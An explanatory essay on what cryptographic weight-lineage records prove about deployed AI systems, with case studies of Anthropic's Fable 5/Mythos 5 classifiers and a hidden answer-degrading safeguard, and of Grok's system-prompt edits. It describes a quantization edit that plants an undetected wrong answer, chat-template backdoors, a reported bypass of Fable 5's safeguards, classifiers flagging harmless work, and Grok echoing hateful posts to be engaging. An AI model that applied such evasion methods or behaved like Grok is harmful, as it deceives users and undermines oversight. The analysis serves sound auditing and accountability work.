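# What a Training Provenance Record for Model Weights Leaves Out of a Deployed AI System

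## What a weight-lineage record proves, and what else a deployed system contains

The core of a large language model is a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds text to the model, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A finished model usually descends from several checkpoints. One company trains a base model on general text, another adjusts it ("fine-tunes" it) on medical or legal documents, and a third may tune the result again so that it refuses certain requests.

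A weight-lineage record documents this descent with a chain of signed statements or cryptographic proofs, one for each step from a checkpoint to the next. Most models have no such record. Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on recovering a model's ancestry from its weights. Publishers can name a parent model, but the site does not verify the entry, and more than 60% of the models have no documented parent. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was released as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outside developers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims about it did not hold up.

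Customers usually use a served system, which combines the weights with instructions, documents, tools, filters and a good deal of ordinary software. How much a lineage record can prove about such a system depends first on what it proves about the weights.

### Commitments, proofs and the chain

A commitment is a short value computed from a file. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives its two usual properties: hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning whoever published the value cannot later produce a different file that fits it. An ordinary cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, is binding but hides less well, because anyone who guesses the content can hash the guess and compare. To prevent this, cryptographers mix in a random number.

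A zero-knowledge proof lets one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a computation produced the claimed result, without revealing the private inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the private inputs beyond the truth of the claim.

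A proof of training is a zero-knowledge proof in which the computation is a training run. Training is harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, a training run takes a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness.

With these pieces the record can be written down. Let θ_0 be the weights of the base model and θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_n the checkpoints that follow. For each checkpoint the developer publishes a commitment:

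c_i = Commit(θ_i)

For each step the developer also publishes a commitment to the training data D_i, a description P_i of the training program, and a proof π_i of this statement:

θ_i = Train(θ_(i−1), D_i, P_i), where θ_(i−1), θ_i and D_i are the contents of the published commitments.

If every π_i checks out, then, barring a break in the cryptography, the weights behind c_n came from the weights behind c_0 by the declared steps, in the declared order, on the committed data. A verifier can establish this while the weights and data remain secret.

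The commitment to the data fixes the examples and any licence labels attached to them, but it is no evidence that the labels are true or the examples any good. A model trained faithfully on bad advice still has a valid chain. The chain also does not show whether the developer tried twenty training programs and published the chain for the one it liked best. The final commitment, c_n, identifies a file, but nothing in the chain shows which file a company loaded onto its servers or what it put around that file. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of production practice, defines reliable lineage as having to show that the data, code, configurations and models approved in validation are those that ended up in production, so a chain that ends at c_n is incomplete by that definition.

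### Verifiable Fine-Tuning and two alternatives

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) built a chain of this kind for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. The trainer freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices A and B beside it, so the layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. Only A and B change, which keeps the proof small enough to be feasible. The public inputs are a hash h_0 of the starting weights, a description Π of the training program (loss, optimizer, learning rates, batch budget, the policy on random seeds) and a commitment c_D to the dataset. The protocol then runs in five stages.

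1. Commit. The trainer hashes every example together with its source, licence and preprocessing code, and joins the hashes into a Merkle tree, a structure whose single top value fixes every entry below it. The trainer publishes that value and h_0.
2. Sample. A sampler draws the batches. With a public seed, the verifier can recompute which examples went into each batch. In private mode the choice stays hidden, and the trainer proves only that each example belongs to the committed set.
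3. ProveUpdate. For every training step the trainer proves that the batch was admissible, that the gradients follow Π within stated tolerances, and that the optimizer moved correctly from its old state to its new one.
4. Aggregate. The trainer folds the proofs of single steps into one proof per epoch (a pass through the data), and those into one final proof.
5. Verify. The verifier checks the final proof against h_0, Π and c_D, and accepts the final weights with their digest h_T.

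A hash chain holds the steps together:

h_(t+1) = H(h_t ‖ H(Δ_t) ‖ η_t ‖ meta_t)

Here Δ_t is the change to the thin matrices at step t, η_t is the learning rate, meta_t identifies the batch and its place in the schedule, and ‖ joins the items end to end. Each value takes in the one before it, so a trainer who drops or reorders a step breaks everything that follows. (The paper also defines h_t as a hash of the weights themselves, which is a different quantity. A user who holds only the finished file needs this other value, because the file alone does not contain the history that went into the chain.)

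The protocol caught the deviations that the researchers planted: the proof failed at once when they spiked the learning rate or altered a constant in the optimizer. They also simulated a rule that medical items may make up at most 5% of an epoch, and an auditor could confirm compliance without reading any examples. This is useful to a regulator who worries about training data. But the base model enters only as a hash, so its pretraining lies outside the proof, and the paper does not claim that the method is ready for fine-tuning that changes all the weights.

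Some of the proved models were slightly under-confident, and the paper suggests that operators correct this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. The paper explains that this doesn't affect the proofs because "decoding is outside the training circuits". An operator can therefore change what users read while every link of the chain stays valid.

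Liang and colleagues take another route with zkLLMPoT. They consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large model, and they certify the result instead. The auditor first fixes an objective, such as prediction error or a score on requests the model ought to refuse, and a band of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences S, and the trainer proves that the committed model attains the value

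v = L(f_θ(S))

where f_θ is the model's computation and L the objective. The order matters: a trainer who knew S in advance could tune the checkpoint to it.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning ties a checkpoint to its history but does not show how the checkpoint behaves. A zkLLMPoT certificate covers only behavior on one set of sequences, S, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. A developer could in principle attach both to the same checkpoint, but the evidence would still cover only the weights. The auditor might well include a system prompt (the instructions an operator places ahead of the user's message) in S, but the proof would not oblige the operator to use the same prompt afterwards. A smaller gap is that the proof runs on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, and the operator may serve a different copy.

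ZKPROV comes closer to what the user sees, because it attaches a proof to each reply. Namazi and colleagues have hospitals in mind as users. An authority signs a description of its dataset, and a provider fine-tunes a model on that dataset. The proof links the signed description, the change in the weights, the prompt and the reply, but it doesn't prove every training step. Namazi and colleagues leave it to other systems to verify that the model computed the reply correctly.

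They also set aside retrieval, which means fetching passages from a document collection and giving them to the model when it is asked a question. Their first reason, which is correct, is that an approved document collection does not show that the underlying model learned only from authorized data. Their second is that they consider training and serving a model with proven data simpler in practice than securely hosting the datasets and governing access to them while the system runs. They leave combining the two approaches to future work.

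The second ground is convenience, and it holds only where the information doesn't change. A closed archive of patient records may qualify, but a price list that changes every quarter does not, since each change would require more fine-tuning and another proof. Passages matter, whether or not they are retrieved, even in the paper's own evaluation, which uses PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with context passages, and gives the model the question and context together.

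### From weights to a reply

Namazi and colleagues write a reply as LLM(W, p), a function of the weights W and the prompt p. Allen and colleagues write y = f_θ(x), with x for the entire input. Both are correct for a bare model. In a product, the user types only a small part of x, and more software handles the output before anyone reads it. A fuller version is

y = F(**θ**, s, h, R, U, d, K, ρ)

where s is the system prompt, h the conversation so far, R the retrieved passages, U the results of tools, d the decoding settings, K the safety classifiers and ρ the routing rule. The lineage record fixes θ, in bold, and none of the other seven arguments.

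In a typical design, a request passes through these components in roughly this order. A safety classifier, a separate model trained to detect unwanted content, checks the message. The router selects the model that will handle it. The harness, the software around the model, places the system prompt before the conversation, searches the document collection and adds the passages it finds. The model then generates its output word by word under the decoding settings. If the output is a request for a tool, such as a currency converter, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again, possibly many times. A classifier may also check the finished reply and block it.

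These arguments do not vary independently. A new line in the system prompt can lead the model to call a different tool, whose result changes the rest of the conversation. An operator who edits s therefore often changes U and h unintentionally. The commitment c_n stays the same because it depends only on θ.

Even θ may not be the weights that produce a given reply, because a router can pass the request to a smaller model that the record does not cover. ZKPROV includes a similar step, in which the provider finds the dataset that best matches each prompt and answers with the weights tuned on that dataset.

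A proof of inference would link the weight-lineage record to an actual output. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the provider publishes commitments to the weights and the input, gives the output y, and proves that y = f_θ(x) for the committed contents. If the commitment to the weights is c_n, the proof shows that the last weights in the lineage produced y. Trusted hardware can instead sign a statement of which program ran, which requires less computation. Neither method shows where x came from. A commitment to x fixes the system prompt and the passages in x but doesn't show that anyone approved them, and a filter can still replace y before it reaches the user.

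Operators often serve a quantized copy of the weights θ, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory. Quantization is not training, so a record that covers only training steps leaves it out. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files, to see whether an outsider could rebuild the file bit for bit from the information on record. None of the 198 had a complete record. All of them lacked the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings, partly because the format has no field for them.

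The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files exactly from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, after supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each block of weights. Honest builds also seem to differ little in quality: the two they compared scored 10.750 and 10.744 on perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. But a dishonest build can change a model's output. By moving values in a single row of a model's word table, each by one rounding step, they made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit triggered none of their three statistical alarms, and only an exact rebuild would expose it. A signature on the quantized file would not help, because it identifies who made the file but does not show that the file is faithful to the source weights.

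Some small, easily forgotten parts ship with the weights. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input, so the wrong tokenizer turns the same sentence into a different sequence of numbers. The chat template is a short script that joins a list of messages into one text, with markers for where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins. Sampling defaults are decoding settings, such as temperature, that apply unless the operator overrides them.

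Liu and Tsai point to attacks that plant a backdoor in the chat template and leave the weights unchanged, and they argue that templates belong in the signed list of a model's parts. An ordinary release signature may already cover the template, since it hashes whatever files the repository contains, but a proof of training does not. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the hash of the preprocessing code might cover the tokenizer, but only the one used in training, and the operator chooses which tokenizer to use in deployment.

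### A bank's assistant

An invented but ordinary example shows how much of a deployed system a weight-lineage record covers. A bank runs a customer-service assistant on its website. The bank fine-tuned an open base model on past conversations with customers and holds a complete lineage record for the resulting weights. The assistant has ten parts.

| Part | At the bank | A change that could alter replies |
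|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base model fine-tuned on past customer conversations | Another round of fine-tuning |
| Serving build | Quantized copy of the weights and the program that runs it | Conversion to fewer bits per weight |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Files shipped with the base model | A corrected template from the supplier |
| System prompt | Tone, product names, a ban on investment advice | One added sentence |
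| Retrieval corpus | Price lists, terms and conditions, help pages | A new price list |
| Tools | Balance lookup, card blocking, branch appointments | New code behind the balance lookup |
| Harness | Builds the input, runs the tools, trims long conversations | Trimming after ten messages where it used to be thirty |
| Safety classifiers | Screen messages for fraud and abuse, and replies for private data | A stricter blocking threshold |
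| Router | Sends simple questions to a smaller model, complaints to staff | A wider definition of "simple" |
| Decoding settings | Low temperature, a cap on reply length | A shorter cap |

Only the change in the first row requires the bank to add a link to its record. The bank can make the other nine changes in an afternoon without affecting the record's validity.

A customer might ask the bank's assistant what it costs to withdraw cash abroad. The harness finds the price list, and the model correctly answers that the fee is 2%. A week later an employee uploads last year's list by mistake, and the model tells the next customer 3%. When that customer complains, the bank can prove to anyone that its model came from the declared base by the declared training on the declared conversations. That proof doesn't help find the fault, which is in a document that was never part of training.

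The bank might collect more lineage records. The safety classifiers and the smaller model behind the router have their own weights, and their makers could in principle supply a record for each. Those records would not include the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message, because that threshold is set in a configuration file.

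## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights with different safety classifiers

The bank's assistant is invented, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are real products, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report published with them, describes them as two configurations of one new model with the same underlying weights. They differ in the software around those weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, which ran behind extra safety classifiers. Mythos 5 ran with some of those classifiers switched off, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software.

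The model was unusually good at research biology and at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic judged these skills too dangerous to release to everyone, so it split the release into two products. Both cost the same.

The name Mythos 5 covered two configurations. In its launch post, Anthropic offered Glasswing partners the model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned a separate arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Including Fable 5, the same weights had three configurations under two names.

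### How the system flags a request

The launch post lists three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic drew the areas so broadly that, at launch, most questions about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones, triggered a classifier.

The cyber safeguard works in two stages, which Anthropic modeled on its earlier "constitutional classifiers". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version built to guard another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations. The probe takes the activations ψ_t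 at word t and computes

p_t = σ(wᵀψ_t + b)

where w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value near 1 indicates harmful content. The probe costs very little because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 operations per word or word fragment. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion operations. The system also averages the probe's scores over neighboring words, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

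If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 to recognize harmful exchanges. The final verdict combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The false refusal rate on that traffic would have been at most 0.05%, since that figure also includes any correct refusals.

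The main gain was in efficiency. The new system needed 3.5% of the computation used by the previous generation of classifiers, which is different from adding 3.5% to the guarded model's own computation. The improvement in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. An earlier paper had reported a rate of 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues list 0.073% for the last-generation system in their comparison, and two intermediate designs did slightly better than the final one.

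Fable 5's classifiers trigger much more often. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable to 0.05% of queries, because one session can contain many queries and the Fable classifiers cover more subjects. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned them conservatively, accepting that they would catch harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

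### What the user gets instead

In the web interface and the apps, the system passes a flagged request to the most recent Claude Opus model, which at launch was the less capable Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model answered. In the Messages API, which developers use to build other software on Claude, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can write code to retry with another model, or opt in to an automatic fallback, which the response records when it happens. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback always applies and developers can't configure it.

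The same question can therefore produce an Opus answer in the app and a refusal in a developer's product. The setting also determines what a cyber evaluation of Fable 5 measures. Anthropic ran the launch post's cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress. Nobody tried to get around the classifiers in these runs. With fallback on, Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so the system card has no separate cyber scores for it.

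The difference between those settings is large. ExploitBench measures how many of 16 milestones a model reaches toward a working exploit for each of 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs.

The classifiers fired after 27 turns on average, in runs of up to 300 turns. With fallback on, the stronger weights would do the work up to that point, and Opus 4.8 would continue from there. This early help plausibly adds little, but Anthropic inferred the near-identical performance from the classifiers firing consistently. A score for Fable 5 with fallback on would have been better evidence.

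Anthropic did publish such scores for other kinds of work:

| Benchmark (score in %) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro: harder repairs across several files | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified: operating a desktop computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

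In the first three rows the classifiers make little or no difference. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, and the score fell by 3.7 points with no change to the weights. That is more than the exchange of one model for another would predict. If the flagged trials were typical ones, the expected score would be

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

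and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Perhaps the flagged tasks were harder than the rest, or perhaps Opus 4.8 loses ground when it picks up another model's half-finished work. The published averages can't separate these explanations. Either way, the score belongs to the served system, and nobody could have calculated it from the scores of the two models alone.

### The hidden fourth safeguard

The launch post left out one safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, reproduces the system card's original paragraphs about it, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chip design. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively instead of falling back to another model, and Anthropic would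 not notify the user.

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- Prompt modification means that the system adds to or rewrites the text that goes into the model, so the model answers a different input from the one the user sent.
- A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v that the system adds to the activations h at some layer, turning h into h + αv, in order to push the output toward or away from some trait. The number α sets the strength of the push.
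- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. LoRA is the best-known form.

An adapter need not apply to every request. If g(x) equals 1 when a detector flags the input x and 0 otherwise, the layer uses

W + g(x)BA

in place of W. Most users would get the original weights and a few would get altered ones, under the same product name.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, close to a third of their requests would have received the weakened treatment. The share would have been smaller if they used it more heavily.

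Anthropic restricted this work because Fable 5 might speed up other developers building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also bind companies willing to break the terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, critics suspected that Anthropic simply didn't want its models to help its competitors. Anthropic could have had both motives, and the restriction would look the same under either.

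The secrecy drew more anger than the restriction. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, believed that these were the first silent interventions Anthropic had announced. Fortune (2026) reported that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it would not. The essay on silent safeguards adds the practical objection that users can't complain about misfires they can't see, and such complaints had helped make Anthropic's visible classifiers more accurate. Because the safeguard was hidden, Anthropic could also have widened it later without outsiders noticing. AI safety researchers, whose tasks often resemble frontier development, could not tell whether they were affected.

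*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that on June 11 Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had first chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to develop. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it ship quickly with few false positives.

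This argument has some force, because a visible classifier with a wider margin will flag more innocent work. One reader commented under the essay that Fable 5 had dropped to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader added that the work was good and that the switch would have gone unnoticed without the notification. A narrow hidden safeguard may well misfire less often than a broad visible one, but it gives the users it affects no reason to try another model.

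There is also some evidence that such changes can have unintended effects on behavior. The revised system card describes the first safeguard as a runtime modification of the model's capabilities. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version, which used the same main checkpoint as the prototypes, did not increase the measures of distress.

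### What the lineage record would show

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same weight-lineage record, ending at the same commitment, c_n. A regulator could not tell from this record which product would answer a question about exploiting a browser and which would block it.

As at the bank, separate records for the fallback model and the classifiers would help only partly. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the second-stage classifier descends from Haiku 4.5, so its record would trace back to a different ancestor from the guarded model's. The probe's learned numbers fit only the guarded model's activations, so if Anthropic retrained that model, it would probably have to retrain the probe too. But the probe isn't descended from the model, and a record that lists parents and children has no obvious place for this dependence. Like the bank's blocking threshold, the factors 0.55 and 0.45 wouldn't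 appear in any of these records.

The three methods of silent modification differ in how they relate to the record. Prompt modification leaves the weights unchanged, so c_n is accurate but gives no information about the modification. An adapter is a change to the weights, learned from training data, but it can be stored in a separate file that a chain ending at the main checkpoint doesn't cover. The record would need a branch from c_n to the adapted version. Akgül and colleagues' protocol is well suited to proving such a branch because it handles this kind of small addition. The protocol would not cover the rule g(x), which determines who gets the adapter.

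Steering vectors don't fit clearly into either category. Adding the constant αv to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, a list of numbers that developers ordinarily count among the weights. The commitment would change if Anthropic saved the altered bias in the weights file, but not if it added the same numbers while the model was running, even though every reply would be identical. So defining "the weights" as the contents of a file doesn't fully determine which computation produced a reply.

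A proof of inference for the weights behind c_n would do better here, because a reply computed with an adapter or a steering vector would generally fail it, as would a reply from Opus 4.8. A company that attached such a proof to every answer could not have secretly used an adapter or a steering vector. It could still have modified the prompt, because the proof doesn't show where the input came from.

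### Does the same model mean the same alignment?

In its launch post, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, in its automated assessment, about as much as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5's alignment will be similar because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

This is an inference from weights to behavior, and the system card contains most of the information needed to test it. The main assessment used the Mythos 5 model alone, in roughly 2,900 simulated investigations, and Anthropic notes that the results don't capture the safeguards or the switching between models. Anthropic also describes Fable 5's overall behavior as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If that's right, "the same underlying model" describes the weights but only partly describes what people use.

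The conclusion mostly holds, but it needs a second premise about the fallback model. More than 95% of Fable 5's sessions involved no fallback, and in those the inference from the weights is reasonable. In the other sessions, the conclusion holds because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, happened to score about as well as Mythos 5. If Anthropic had chosen a fallback model with much worse behavior, the conclusion would have been wrong for every flagged request, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would still have had identical weights.

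Anthropic also ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on, of about 440 investigations per model, using only scenarios designed to elicit misuse. Fable 5 fell back in over half of the transcripts and appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. Judging Fable 5 by its weights alone was therefore too pessimistic about misuse, because that left out the classifiers. There is less reason to expect the classifiers to affect behavior that the model initiates, such as claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't, so the tests on Mythos 5 are probably a fair guide to how Fable 5 behaves there. This remains an assumption, because the smaller audit reported only on misuse.

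Two other things weaken the inference. First, before the release Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and it dealt with most of the problem by editing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. Another company's product built on the same weights doesn't automatically include that prompt. Second, the hidden safeguard was still in place at launch. The launch post says that Fable 5 performs effectively like Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback. This was false for the small share of traffic in which Anthropic was deliberately weakening the answers, and those sessions had no fallback to reveal it.

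### From the June withdrawal to version 5.2

Both products had been on the market for three days when the US government applied export controls to them on June 12. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

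Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the change to the product as a newly trained cyber classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The post doesn't mention retraining the model itself, and the product kept its name, so the weights probably didn't change between June and July, though Anthropic doesn't expressly confirm this. If Anthropic had published the commitment c_n on June 9 and again on July 1, along with evidence that its servers were running the committed file, customers could have checked whether the weights had changed.

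In the week of the withdrawal, Anthropic also began replacing the hidden safeguard with visible fallback. If the hidden safeguard used an adapter, removing it changed the weights that answered some requests, so it would be a little too simple to say that only the safeguards changed. The main checkpoint stayed the same.

Anthropic kept changing the system under the same product name. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Someone who asked Fable 5 to interpret a set of lab results in June would probably have received an answer from Opus 4.8. In mid-August, the same question would more likely have gone to Fable 5 itself, or to Opus 5 if a classifier still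 flagged it. Three different sets of weights could have answered the same question without any new entry in Fable 5's lineage record.

Later versions keep this arrangement but set different limits. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, its safeguards permit some searching for vulnerabilities that Fable 5's blocked. Anthropic's November 9 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. Organizations that work in security or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through two verification programs, so whether a virologist's question reaches the 5.2 weights can depend on whether an application is approved.

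## Grok on X in 2025: changes to the system prompt

Editing a system prompt takes much less work than rewriting rules and retraining a classifier, which Anthropic did to change how Fable 5 handled biology questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Users of Musk's social network X can call Grok by writing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public, so the effects of these edits were unusually easy to see.

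### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model has no separate input for instructions. For each request, the harness uses the chat template T to join the system prompt s, the earlier conversation h and the new message m into one text:

x = T(s, h, m)

The model computes every word of its reply from its entire input, including the system prompt, so a single sentence in that prompt can affect the whole reply. Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. The weights therefore determine how strongly a model follows the system prompt, but they don't contain the prompt itself, which the harness inserts into every request.

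When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). A prompt edit fits that schedule much more easily than retraining does. An operator can edit the prompt's text file and send it to the servers in minutes, while preparing data, retraining a large model and testing the new checkpoint can take weeks, though a narrow fine-tune is quicker.

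Many products have more than one layer of instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the model's developer writes one prompt and the company that builds a product adds another. Each sees only its own prompt, and the user sees neither. Grok on X was a simpler case, because xAI both made the model and ran the bot.

### The unauthorized edit of May 14

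At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt without authorization. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists examples about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and by the next day Grok appeared to behave normally on this subject.

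xAI explained that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not disclose the wording. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to accept the claims as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats this as weak evidence, since language models often make things up.

On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly as a side effect of the edit. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" on one subject had affected Grok's answers on another. This is plausible, but it relies on Grok's own account of its prompt, and xAI did not say whether the edit and the Holocaust remarks were connected.

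xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated history of every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Sixteen hours in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes unprovoked (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI traced this to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and switched the bot off 16 hours later, at 3:13 PM on July 8.

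The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full explanation. The update changed code that runs before the bot's request reaches the model, and this code appended eleven obsolete instructions. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that take out parts of a system to see which of them cause a behavior. It identified three lines, which told Grok to:

- speak bluntly, without fear of offending "politically correct" people
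- pick up on a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in the reply
- answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without repeating information from the post

xAI tied only the second line to an effect of its own: Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. For the three lines together, xAI reported that Grok set aside its core values to be engaging, and that it reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought into the thread. The wording suggests that the third line supplied the push to engage and the first the permission to offend, but xAI did not separate them. Its statement also gave no failure rates, so it is unclear whether any one line would have been enough.

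Most of the other eight lines were routine, such as instructions to answer in the language of the post and to leave out links. One told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That looks like a more likely cause than an instruction to match a post's tone, but xAI did not single it out in its ablations. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompt xAI published in May had also called Grok "extremely skeptical". A reviewer who had only read the eleven lines might well have removed the wrong one.

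A rival explanation was that xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend. On July 8, Fortune (2025) reported that users blamed a shift to the right on a new line that told Grok to assume some media information was biased. Another published line allowed "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them. xAI removed this permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but the prompt of the newer Grok 4 contained it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The published and appended lines could have worked together. The only evidence that separates their effects is xAI's ablations, which outsiders could not repeat on the live system.

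xAI called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is a fair description of what changed. xAI reported that no other service running on a Grok model was affected, and KEYT, a local news station, noted that people could still talk to Grok in its private tab after xAI had frozen the public account. But the weights also contributed to the result, because they determined how the model acted on an instruction to reflect a post's tone. Another model given the same eleven lines might have refused to join in. A weight-lineage record would have been the same before, during and after the 16 hours.

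### Did publishing the prompts help?

An earlier incident is the best argument for openness about system prompts. In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI did not yet publish its prompts on GitHub, but it let users see them, and several found the line. xAI removed it at once, co-founder Igor Babuschkin told critics in posts quoted by Fortune (2025). He took the episode as proof that the system was working.

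In July the GitHub history was much less useful. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) searched the history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that xAI had never published it. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison proposed updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have caught the July fault, because the repository holds templates and the faulty code added its lines from elsewhere. To catch such a fault, automatic publication would have to copy the text that reaches the model.

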